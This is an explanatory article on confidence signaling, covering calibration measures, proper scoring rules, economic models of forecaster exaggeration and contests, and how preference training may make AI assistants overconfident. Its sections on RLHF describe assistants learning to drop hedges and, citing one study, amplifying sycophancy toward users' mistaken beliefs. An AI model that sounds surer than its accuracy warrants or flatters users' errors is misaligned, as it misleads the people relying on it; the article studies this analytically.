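# Confidence signaling by experts and overconfident answers from preference-trained AI

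## What do calibration, exaggeration and preference training mean?

Confidence signaling is the way people show, through tone, wording or a number, how sure they are of what they say. Economists have modelled it for forecasters, analysts and other experts whose careers depend on their reputations. In some of these models, experts who want to look well informed gain by sounding surer, or predicting something bolder, than the evidence supports. In others, the same wish makes them timid. Developers build an AI assistant from a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, and train it partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people like answers that sound sure, this training may also produce assistants that sound surer than they should.

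*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people read an AI's expressions of doubt, using the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" as an illustration. An AI could correctly answer "It's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." A rater, someone who compares AI answers to produce training data, would probably pick the first. A rater who knows the capital has a good reason to, since the hedge adds words and makes the answer less useful. A rater who doesn't know it can judge only by the tone. The participants in the experiments were in the same position as this second rater, because they saw only a hard capital-city question and the opening words of a reply. They chose to rely on plainly worded replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that opened with a claim of certainty. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose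 to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the answers are right, so it can't be judged from a single reply. An assistant that opens a hundred replies with "I'm not sure, maybe" is well calibrated if fifty of them are right and underconfident if ninety-five are.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same must hold at every other level. No finite test can check every level. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by bin size:

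ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and attaches a confidence of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 to each. With bins 0.2 wide, the sum looks like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

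The ECE is 0.34. Overconfidence, meaning confidence in excess of accuracy on average over the whole set, is only 0.14, because average confidence is 0.74 and six of the ten answers are right. The two cautious answers were both correct, and that underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence in the average while adding to the ECE. So a high ECE alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident. (Ten answers are also far too few for a real estimate. Two coin-flip guesses both come out right a quarter of the time.)

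*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes other weaknesses of ECE. It depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten answers in a single bin lowers the ECE above to 0.14. ECE is also easy to game. An assistant that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, but its user couldn't tell which four were wrong. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) makes the same point about weather forecasters, who can pass a calibration test by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day.

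The Brier score detects this. It is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The ten answers in the table score 0.33. Reporting 0.6 for every answer would score 0.24. An assistant that sorted the same ten questions into five at 0.8 (four right) and five at 0.4 (two right) would score 0.20, although the ECE would be zero in both of these cases.

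The Brier score also makes honesty the best policy. Write p for the forecaster's belief and q for the probability the forecaster reports. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score.

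Small changes to the payment can destroy this property. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.6. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.6 carries an expected penalty of 0.24, and reporting 0.65 carries 0.2425. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the honest report carries 0.48 and the inflated one 0.47. By the same arithmetic, the best report is 1, with an expected penalty of 0.40, so a forecaster who is 60% confident does best by claiming certainty. Trading profit has a similar fault as a measure of forecasting skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score partly because an agent can raise its profit by betting more on near-certain events without predicting any better. Some developers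 now also use proper scores as training rewards.

### Two kinds of exaggeration

The forecaster who believes 0.6 and reports 1 exaggerates in one sense of the word: the reported probability lies nearer to 0 or 1 than the belief does. Economists more often use the word for point forecasts, single numbers such as next year's growth rate. There the yardstick is the common prior, meaning what everybody expected before the forecaster learned anything private. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, write the honest forecast as a weighted average:

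honest forecast = [τ/(τ + ν)] × s + [ν/(τ + ν)] × μ

Here s is the forecaster's private signal, μ is the mean of the common prior, and τ and ν are their precisions (the inverse of the variance). If everyone initially expects growth of 2%, the forecaster's private signal indicates 4%, and the two sources are equally precise, the honest forecast is 3%. A forecast of 3.5% is exaggerated and one of 2.5% is conservative. Past forecasts can reveal this kind of exaggeration because high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, whereas an honest forecast is uncorrelated with its error.

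A forecaster who predicts 3.5% growth hasn't said how certain they are. The two senses can even conflict. If the usual chance of rain is 10%, a forecaster with better data might believe today's chance is 30%. Reporting 20% would be conservative relative to the prior, but the forecaster would sound surer that the day will stay dry, because 20% is closer to zero. If they reported 45% instead, they would be exaggerating relative to the prior while sounding less sure. So a theorem about bold growth forecasts doesn't automatically apply to AI assistants, where researchers measure probabilities and wording.

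### Where a language model's confidence shows

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, called token confidence. Users almost never see it. It works best when the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test. Longer answers get lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often correct for length.

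Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in the text itself, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words, such as a hedge or "I'm certain". Readers also seem to take the absence of such words as a sign of certainty, judging by the participants who relied on plain replies.

These measures can give very different results. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer and measured its confidence in that answer in three ways. The ECE was 0.03 when they used the token probability of the word "true", 0.17 when the model wrote a percentage, and 0.27 when it chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The last figure may be partly due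 to the scoring, which converted the phrases into numbers and counted "very high" as 1.0. Even so, a claim that a model is well calibrated is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence it refers to.

### From raters' choices to an assistant

Preference training uses comparisons of answers to adjust a model. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps of RLHF.

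The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns to imitate example answers. The result serves as the reference model. It produces two answers to each of many prompts, and raters mark the one they prefer. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden score r and that the difference in scores sets the odds of the choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

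Next the developer trains a reward model to recover these scores. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number per answer. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of the logistic loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If three in four raters prefer the unhedged answer about Mauritania to the hedged one, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the unhedged answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. This loss is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, so the best reward model predicts probabilities that match how often raters choose each answer. But the model is predicting approval, so whether Nouakchott is the capital affects its scores only as far as the raters know and care.

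In the last step the developer adjusts the assistant to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The penalty keeps the assistant in territory where the reward model is still accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. This problem has an exact solution:

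new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the flat and the hedged answer equal probability, and the reward gap is the 1.1 from above. With β = 1, the flat answer gets 75% of the probability the two share, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.5 it gets 90%. With β = 0.1 the odds are about 59,000 to 1, so the hedged answer almost never appears. Even if only 55% of raters prefer the flat answer, β = 0.1 raises its share from 50% to 88%.

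Real training only approximates this optimum. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which targets the same optimum without a separate reward model. They solve the formula for the reward, put the result into the logistic loss, and train the assistant directly on the raters' comparisons. This removes one stage between the comparisons and the assistant, but DPO does not filter out bias in the comparisons.

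### A causal chain with four links

Put together, these pieces suggest how preference training could make an assistant overconfident:

1. Raters favour answers that sound sure, by more than the accuracy of those answers justifies.
2. Reward models learn this taste from the raters' choices.
3. Training against the reward model amplifies it in the assistant.
4. The assistant's confidence outruns its accuracy, and calibration falls.

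Some preference for confidence is healthy. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an unbiased reward model should rank answers, from best to worst: correct and unhedged, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and unhedged. Raters who followed that order would teach an assistant to sound sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. The problem arises when raters can't tell that an answer is wrong. They may also be reacting more to doubt than to confidence. In public comparison datasets, Zhou and colleagues found that raters marked down hedges but showed no preference for "I'm certain", a pattern that would push assistants toward plain statements rather than declarations of certainty.

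For the second link, there is direct evidence of a bias but not of its cause. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of wrong answers that were identical except that one opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models tended to score the answer without that opening higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models also tend to score the same answer higher when a higher confidence number follows it.

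For the third link, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when the reference model's answers with the trait have a higher average exp(reward/β) than its answers without it. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They apply the result to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but the algebra holds for any trait, including flat, unhedged wording. The shift is proportional to the share of the reference model's answers that have the trait times the share that lack it, so optimisation can reduce hedging only slightly if the reference model almost never hedges.

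The fourth link doesn't follow from the third. If the reference model hedged too much, some loss of hedging would improve calibration. Token confidence can also rise when raters don't care about tone. For example, if the reference model puts 0.6 on Nouakchott and 0.4 on another city, and raters prefer Nouakchott because it is correct, with the same reward gap of 1.1, then at β = 0.5 token confidence in Nouakchott rises to 0.93. This concentration of probability on fewer answers, called sharpening, can ruin token calibration even if the first link doesn't hold. A drop in calibration after training is therefore weak evidence for the chain as a whole. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found worse calibration in the chat versions of six models than in the base versions, with ECE higher by 0.16 on average. But the chat versions had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and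 the comparison can't separate their effects.

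## Does wanting to look well informed make an expert exaggerate?

Wanting to look well informed sometimes makes experts exaggerate, but in the basic economic model it has the opposite effect. Experts in that model care only about being thought well informed, and they know no more about their own ability than their audience does. They gain by staying too close to what everyone already believes. Experts gain from exaggerating when they know how good they are and the audience treats a bold forecast as a sign of ability.

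Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, set out the model in its general form. An expert privately receives a signal about some state of the world, such as next year's growth. The expert's ability determines how informative the signal is: able experts' signals tend to fall close to the truth, while weak experts' signals are mostly noise. The expert then sends a report to an evaluator, who could be a client, an employer or the market as a whole. Later the evaluator learns the true state and uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about the expert's ability:

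P(ability | report, state) = P(ability) × P(report | state, ability) ÷ P(report | state)

In the model, the expert's payoff depends only on perceived ability and rises with it. Economists call the expert's reports cheap talk because choosing one report over another doesn't directly change the payoff. The expert has no stake in what people do with the advice, so the model doesn't cover a stock analyst whose bank wants to sell the shares.

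To apply the formula, the evaluator has to assume something about how experts turn signals into reports. The results below depend mostly on that assumption.

### Why honest forecasts fail

In the growth-forecast model above, with a prior mean of 0 and both precisions equal to 1, the honest forecast is half the signal. An expert who receives a signal of 2 therefore has an honest forecast of 1. If the expert reports 1, an evaluator who believes that experts report their honest forecasts doubles it and correctly infers that the signal was 2.

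The evaluator judges ability by the distance between the inferred signal and the outcome, because able experts' signals have smaller errors. The expert expects the outcome to be about 1, so a signal of 2 will probably look too high. The expert would look more able if the evaluator inferred a signal of 1, which a forecast of 0.5 achieves.

| Forecast | Signal the evaluator infers | Expected squared gap, inferred signal to outcome | Expected squared error of the forecast |
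|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 (honest) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Forecasting 0.5 improves the expert's reputation but makes the forecast worse. The general rule, from Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting*, is that an expert facing a trusting evaluator puts a weight of only w² on the signal, where w is the weight an honest forecast puts on it. This shading disappears if the signal is perfect or if there is no common prior. For a given signal, it is largest when the signal and the prior are equally precise, as they are here. If the signal were nine times as precise as the prior, the expert would forecast 1.62 instead of the honest 1.8.

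Marinovic and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest between the evaluator and the expert. The evaluator wants to remove the public information from the forecast to see what the expert contributed. The expert wants that contribution to look as close to the truth as possible, and public information helps the expert achieve that.

The shading also depends on the evaluator working back from the forecast to the signal while assuming that the forecast was honest. The expert would forecast honestly if the evaluator mistook the forecast for the raw signal, or committed in advance to judging experts by the distance between forecast and outcome. Such a commitment is hard to keep, because once the outcome is known, the evaluator can learn more about ability by working out the signal.

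When signals can take any value in a range, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that truthful reporting fails for almost every combination of prior beliefs and payoffs. They found two special cases in which experts still report truthfully. In one, there is no prior information. In the other, each signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so the expert can impress only by predicting the outcome exactly, and reporting the signal is the only guess with a real chance of doing that. In their main examples the bias is toward the expected outcome, but they don't show that this holds in every case.

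Yes-or-no questions leave more room for honesty. Suppose experts' signals are right 70% of the time on average. If the prior chance of "yes" is between 30% and 70%, the expert's signal outweighs it, and reporting the signal truthfully gives the best chance of being right. At a prior of 80%, an expert with a "no" signal still gives "yes" a 63% chance and does best to claim a "yes" signal. This conservative answer sounds as confident as one from an expert whose evidence supports it.

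The expected answer can also come from other experts. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart and gets an informative signal, or dumb and gets a meaningless one, and neither knows which type they are. Suppose again that signals are right 70% of the time on average, and that everyone initially gives the investment a 60% chance of success. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. If the second gets a bad signal, the two signals cancel out and the chance returns to 60%, so the second manager invests too.

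Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. The original model restricted the starting odds, to exactly 50% in the symmetric case. At 50%, opposing signals cancel out and leave the second manager indifferent, so shared mistakes are needed to break the tie. At almost any other starting odds, herding can arise without them.

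### Experts who know their own ability

Now suppose that experts know how good they are. The prior still has a mean of 0 and a precision of 1. Able experts have signals with a precision of 4, and weak experts have signals with a precision of 1/4. Both kinds receive a signal of 2. The able expert's honest forecast is 1.6. The weak expert knows that the signal is mostly noise and forecasts 0.4.

The able expert's honest forecasts will be more than 1 away from the prior mean about 26% of the time, and the weak expert's only 2.5% of the time. So an evaluator who expects honest forecasts will take one this far from the mean as a sign of ability before the outcome is known.

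A forecast that misses still counts against the expert, but expected squared error is lowest at the honest forecast and rises very slowly around it. If the able expert says 1.7 instead of 1.6, expected squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.21. The expert benefits from looking bolder with even a small step away from the prior. This is why experts gain by exaggerating in Ottaviani and Sørensen's normal model (Proposition 6), when they know their ability and the evaluator expects them to report their posterior mean.

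Even experts who know their own ability are pulled toward the prior if the evaluator expects to hear their raw signal instead of their considered forecast. An extreme report then makes an expert look weak, because weak experts' signals contain more noise and so are extreme more often. If the evaluator expects a considered forecast, an extreme report makes the expert look able, because able experts have less reason to discount their signals and so make extreme forecasts more often.

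Experts are more tempted to exaggerate when nobody checks the outcome. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on a project. The market judges the manager by those decisions without seeing how the project turns out. Able managers learn faster, so they react more strongly to new information. A manager who wants to look like a fast learner therefore exaggerates private information at first. Later the same manager becomes too conservative and won't change the investment when new information arrives, because a large change would suggest that the earlier information was poor.

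The manager's payoff also depends directly on the investment, so this isn't cheap talk. Exaggerating lowers that part of the payoff, which limits how much the manager exaggerates. The market can then work out what the manager knew, but the manager still has to exaggerate to avoid looking weak.

Outcomes may not do much to discourage exaggeration if the evaluator uses them crudely. Zitzewitz (2001), in *Essays in organizational economics*, modelled clients who judge forecasters with a simple statistical technique instead of full Bayesian updating. More able forecasters differ more from the consensus on average, and clients learn how much a forecaster differs sooner than whether the forecaster is exaggerating. That is plausible, since the difference is visible in the forecasts themselves, while detecting exaggeration takes a run of outcomes. The model implies that forecasters should exaggerate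 more when clients underrate them, when outcomes are especially noisy, and when they expect to make few further forecasts. Zitzewitz found all three patterns in equity analysts' earnings forecasts. These patterns are better evidence for the mechanism than exaggeration alone, because many other motives could make analysts exaggerate.

These models predict different effects of age. If people learn their own ability over a career, novices should be cautious and veterans bold. Prendergast and Stole's manager instead starts bold and becomes cautious over the life of a single project. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies by other economists in which older forecasters strayed further from the consensus and older fund managers followed bolder strategies. These findings fit the career prediction, but only loosely, because older professionals differ from younger ones in many ways besides self-knowledge.

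A recent model gives a reason for caution at the top. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert recommends either a safe or a risky option, and people see whether the risky option would have worked only if someone tries it. Without any bonus for success, the expert recommends the risk only if its chance of success is at least

reputational loss from failure ÷ (gain from success + loss from failure)

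If an expert has as much to gain as to lose, the threshold is 50%. An eminent expert with three times as much to lose as to gain needs 75%. But eminence leads to caution only on the assumption that failures become more damaging relative to successes as reputation grows. Lukyanov and Vlasova also describe cases in which the relationship reverses.

### Why a rational evaluator isn't fooled

In the growth example, the expert gained by forecasting 0.5 because the evaluator believed that forecasts were honest. A rational evaluator would expect this shading, multiply the 0.5 by four, and again infer a signal of 2. The expert, who still wants the evaluator to infer a signal of 1, would then have to forecast 0.25. If the evaluator expected that too, the forecast would fall to 0.125, and so on. No forecasting rule that lets the evaluator recover the exact signal is stable.

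Ottaviani and Sørensen show that vaguer statements can be stable. In one equilibrium, the expert reveals only whether the signal was above or below the prior mean. With the numbers used here, an evaluator who hears "above" expects growth of about 0.56. An expert with a signal of 2, whose honest forecast is 1, sends the same message as an expert with a signal of 0.2, whose honest forecast is 0.1, and has no credible way to say more.

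The evaluator's estimate is too low in one case and too high in the other, but the errors cancel out on average, because 0.56 is the mean of the honest forecasts of everyone who says "above". The same argument works for any message m in any equilibrium. By the law of iterated expectations,

E[state | m] = E[ E[state | expert's information] | m ]

So the evaluator's beliefs are unbiased on average but less precise than they could be. In the example, the evaluator's expected squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.5 under honest forecasting and 1 without an expert. There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which reports carry no information and the evaluator ignores them.

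Experts as a group gain nothing by trying to look well informed. If evaluators update by Bayes' rule, their estimates of ability can't rise on average. The expected payoff is therefore the same in every equilibrium if the payoff is proportional to perceived ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that concern about relative reputation doesn't change experts' behaviour if their signals are independent conditional on the state and their abilities, and payoffs are linear in the evaluator's beliefs. Forecasting contests create different incentives because they reward only the most accurate entrant.

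Individual experts can still lean one way in equilibrium. This can happen on a yes-or-no question when experts know their own ability and the prior strongly favours "yes". In the most informative equilibrium, able experts with a "no" signal say "no", even when they think "yes" is more likely. Weak experts with the same signal say "no" only some of the time. Saying "no" therefore signals ability, which compensates for the greater risk of being wrong.

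This makes the theory hard to test on real forecasts. Equilibrium forecasts, like honest ones, are uncorrelated with their errors, so an unbiased record doesn't show that experts reported everything they knew. Researchers would need the experts' private information to check, and they rarely have it. Honest forecasts also vary less than outcomes and miss the extreme years, so this pattern doesn't prove that experts are timid. In the growth example, honest forecasts have half the variance of the outcome.

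An expert who wants to look well informed but doesn't know their own ability will make forecasts that are too conservative if the evaluator takes them at face value. An evaluator who believes a forecast of 0.5 will underestimate growth by 0.5 on average and will also think too highly of the expert. An expert who knows their own ability is likely to exaggerate instead. With a rational evaluator, an expert who doesn't know their own ability can still be somewhat conservative if they care about accuracy as well as reputation.

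### A test with nested balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the yes-or-no version in a laboratory, where they could control what each person knew. Each ball had a coloured shell, which served as the signal, and a hidden coloured core, which represented the state of the world. The ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core. In the uninformative urn, half the shells were blue and half orange, whatever the colour of the core.

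The reporter saw the ball's shell but didn't know which urn the ball came from, and announced a colour. The evaluator then saw the announcement and the ball's core, and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. The reporter's pay was proportional to this estimate, while the evaluator earned more for accurate estimates. For simplicity, reporters could misreport only orange shells, and they committed to a plan before seeing the shell. Ninety-four people played 64 rounds each, changing partners every round.

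The experimenters varied how predictable the core was. In some rounds, 60% of cores were blue, and an orange shell meant a 67% chance of an orange core. Truthful reporting is one of several equilibria in those rounds. In the other rounds, 80% of cores were blue, and an orange shell meant only a 43% chance of an orange core. The only equilibrium in those rounds is for the reporter to say "blue" every time.

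Among experienced players, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% of the time in the 80% rounds. As the theory predicts, people were less willing to report a surprising signal when the expected answer was more certain. But the theory also predicts that nobody would be truthful in the 80% rounds, where truthfulness hurt reporters by lowering the evaluator's average estimate by about 10 percentage points. Around 30% of reporters were mostly truthful in both conditions, perhaps because they disliked lying. Another 41% mostly misreported in both, and only 15% switched in the way the theory describes.

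The near-even split in the 60% rounds is less surprising. Given how evaluators actually behaved, telling the truth raised their average estimate by only 2.4 points, so reporters had little reason to prefer either plan.

The evaluators departed from the theory as well. When reporters misreport more often, a "blue" announcement contains less information about the urn, so it should matter less whether the core turns out to be blue. Meloso and colleagues compared evaluators' average estimates with those of a Bayesian who knew how often reporters had told the truth:

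| After a "blue" report | Actual estimate, 60% rounds | Bayesian estimate, 60% rounds | Actual estimate, 80% rounds | Bayesian estimate, 80% rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core was blue | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Core was orange | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| Difference | 19 points | 17 points | 26 points | 11 points |

The difference should have shrunk in the 80% rounds, but it grew. Evaluators punished wrong reports most heavily in the condition where a wrong report was the weakest evidence about the reporter. Their behaviour fits a learning rule that treats accuracy as evidence of honesty. With 80% of cores blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is usually right, and an evaluator following this rule would come to trust such reporters more. Evaluators don't seem to have been simply confused, since their estimates after "orange" reports, which were always truthful, hardly changed between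 conditions. Their mistake was useful in one way, because punishing wrong "blue" reports reduced the reward for misreporting, though not by enough to make truthfulness the better strategy in the 80% rounds.

The experimenters then replaced the evaluators with computers programmed to treat every report as truthful, and recruited 47 new reporters. In the 60% rounds, where honesty is the best strategy with such an evaluator, the share of truthful reports rose by 17 points to about two-thirds. It hardly changed in the 80% rounds. Another 48 people faced computers programmed to start from a neutral position and adjust their trust in reporters with experience. These people behaved much like reporters facing human evaluators.

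The experiment is good evidence that experts are pulled toward the expected answer, at least when they can only name one of two colours and can't say how sure they are. It didn't test Proposition 6, because reporters never knew whether their own signal was reliable.

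## When does competition make forecasts too extreme?

Competition makes forecasts too extreme when the most accurate forecaster wins the whole prize and no contestant is far ahead of the rest. The evaluator in the reputational model judged each expert separately, but a contestant's winnings also depend on how many rivals are right, and rivals tend to cluster near the consensus.

### Sharing the prize

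Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled a contest in which a very large number of forecasters submit their forecasts at the same time, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the outcome. With so many entrants, somebody always hits it exactly. A forecaster therefore wins only by being exactly right, and shares the prize with everyone else who is. The expected payoff from a forecast c is

(density of the forecaster's belief at c) ÷ (density of rivals' forecasts at c if the outcome is c)

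In the earlier growth example, the prior mean is 0, both precisions are 1, and a forecaster with a signal of 2 has an honest forecast of 1. If all the rivals forecast honestly, the forecaster's options compare as follows, with the honest forecast as the baseline:

| Forecast | Chance of being right | Number of winners if right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
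| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.65 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.45 |

Moving the forecast from 1 to 1.1 lowers the chance of being right by only 1%, because the forecaster's probability distribution is nearly flat around its peak. But it cuts the number of winners by 10%. The rivals all put half their weight on the prior, so fewer of them are right when the outcome is far from 0. The best reply in this example is to forecast 2, the raw signal.

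The rivals can work this out too. If they all reported their raw signals, the number of winners would be the same wherever the outcome fell, and the best reply would be an honest forecast. The equilibrium lies between these cases. Each forecaster puts a weight of

C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] ÷ 2ν

on the signal, where τ is the precision of the signal and ν that of the prior. With both equal to 1, C is 0.618, compared with an honest weight of 0.5, and a signal of 2 leads to a forecast of 1.24.

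Badly informed forecasters exaggerate most in relative terms. When the signal is nine times as precise as the prior, C is 0.908, close to the honest weight of 0.9. When the signal is a tenth as precise as the prior, C is 0.27, about three times the honest weight of 0.09. As private information disappears, the distribution of forecasts approaches the prior, even though the forecasters' beliefs are nearly identical.

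This exaggeration raises the expected squared error of each forecast only from 0.5 to 0.53, and a reader who knows the forecasters' rule can recover the signal exactly. In the reputational equilibrium, the error is 0.68 and the lost information cannot be recovered. Exaggeration even improves the average of many forecasts taken at face value. Honest forecasters all put weight on the same prior, so their average stays too close to it even after averaging removes their private errors. In the example, the average's expected squared error falls from 0.25 with honest forecasts to 0.15 with contest forecasts.

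### When reputation and competition pull in opposite directions

Real forecasters usually care about both their reputation and their rank. Marinovic and colleagues put the two together by multiplying a reputational payoff, raised to the power δ, by a contest payoff, raised to the power 1 − δ. They measure reputational concern by θ = δ/(1 − δ). In equilibrium,

forecast = (1 − α)μ + αs

where μ is the prior mean, s is the signal, and

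α = [√(τ(4ν + τ) − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ] ÷ 2ν

With both precisions equal to 1, this simplifies to α = (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2.

| Reputational concern θ | Weight on signal α | Forecast after a signal of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure contest) | 0.618 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 0.41 |

The two incentives cancel out at exactly θ = 0.25. Forecasters exaggerate when θ is lower and are conservative when it is higher. As θ approaches 1, the weight on the signal falls to zero, and beyond that point no equilibrium of this kind exists. Forecasters can then communicate only in vague categories, as in the pure reputational model. The value 0.25 is specific to this example, since it depends on both precisions and on how the model combines the payoffs. But whatever the precisions, forecasters in this model are honest only if θ happens to equal the value at which the incentives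 cancel out.

Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to 1,318 forecasts of annual US output growth published in *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004. They inferred the weight on private signals from how closely forecasts followed actual growth, and the quality of those signals from how widely the forecasts were scattered. The estimated weight was 0.27, about twice the honest weight of 0.13. With the same precisions, the weight in a pure contest would be about 0.32.

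The estimate is less certain than the number of forecasts suggests. There were only 33 years of outcomes, and the statistics treat the data as independent draws, so a few surprising years could change the estimate a lot. It also doesn't prove that contests cause the exaggeration. Forecasters who sincerely overrate their own information would also give it too much weight, and forecasters who start from different priors would look as if they were exaggerating.

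### From growth rates to probabilities

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that competition also distorts reported probabilities. Forecasters paid under a proper scoring rule normally do best by reporting what they believe. But when two forecasters paid this way also care about beating each other, each should typically report a probability for the event that is closer to 0 or 1 than their belief.

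*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Forecaster A believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and forecaster B believes 0.9. If both report honestly, A gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which A considers 20% likely. If A reports 0.91 instead, A wins whenever the event happens, which A considers 80% likely. This raises A's expected Brier penalty only from 0.160 to 0.172. Even a bonus for winning of just over 2% of the difference between the best and worst possible scores would make the lie worthwhile.

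The first forecaster in this example knows what the rival will report. Against a rival who reports 0.7, an honest 0.8 already wins whenever the event happens, so there is no reason to exaggerate. Suppose instead that the forecaster knows nothing about the rival and thinks every report from 0 to 1 is equally likely, whatever the outcome. With a belief p and a report q, the chance of winning is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

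This is a straight line in q, so a forecaster who cares only about winning should report 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. If the forecaster also pays the Brier penalty, and winning carries a bonus B, the best report is

q = p + B(p − ½)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With a bonus of 0.2, a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.86, and a belief of 0.2 becomes 0.14.

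Events that this forecaster rates at 0.86 happen 80% of the time. The forecaster looks overconfident but has perfectly calibrated beliefs. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who understands the incentives can correct for them. In the example, however, the decision maker can't distinguish between beliefs above about 0.92, because they all lead to a report of 1. This kind of exaggeration matters for AI assistants, although the outcome, not a rater, determines the winner of this contest.

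Some contestants plan this openly. The data-science competition company Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Even without a prize, scoring rules can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and several related platforms isn't proper.

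### Can a contest reward honesty?

A contest can reward honesty if it picks the winner partly by chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly the best choice in every situation. A contest without randomness has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so an honest report can't always do strictly better than every alternative.

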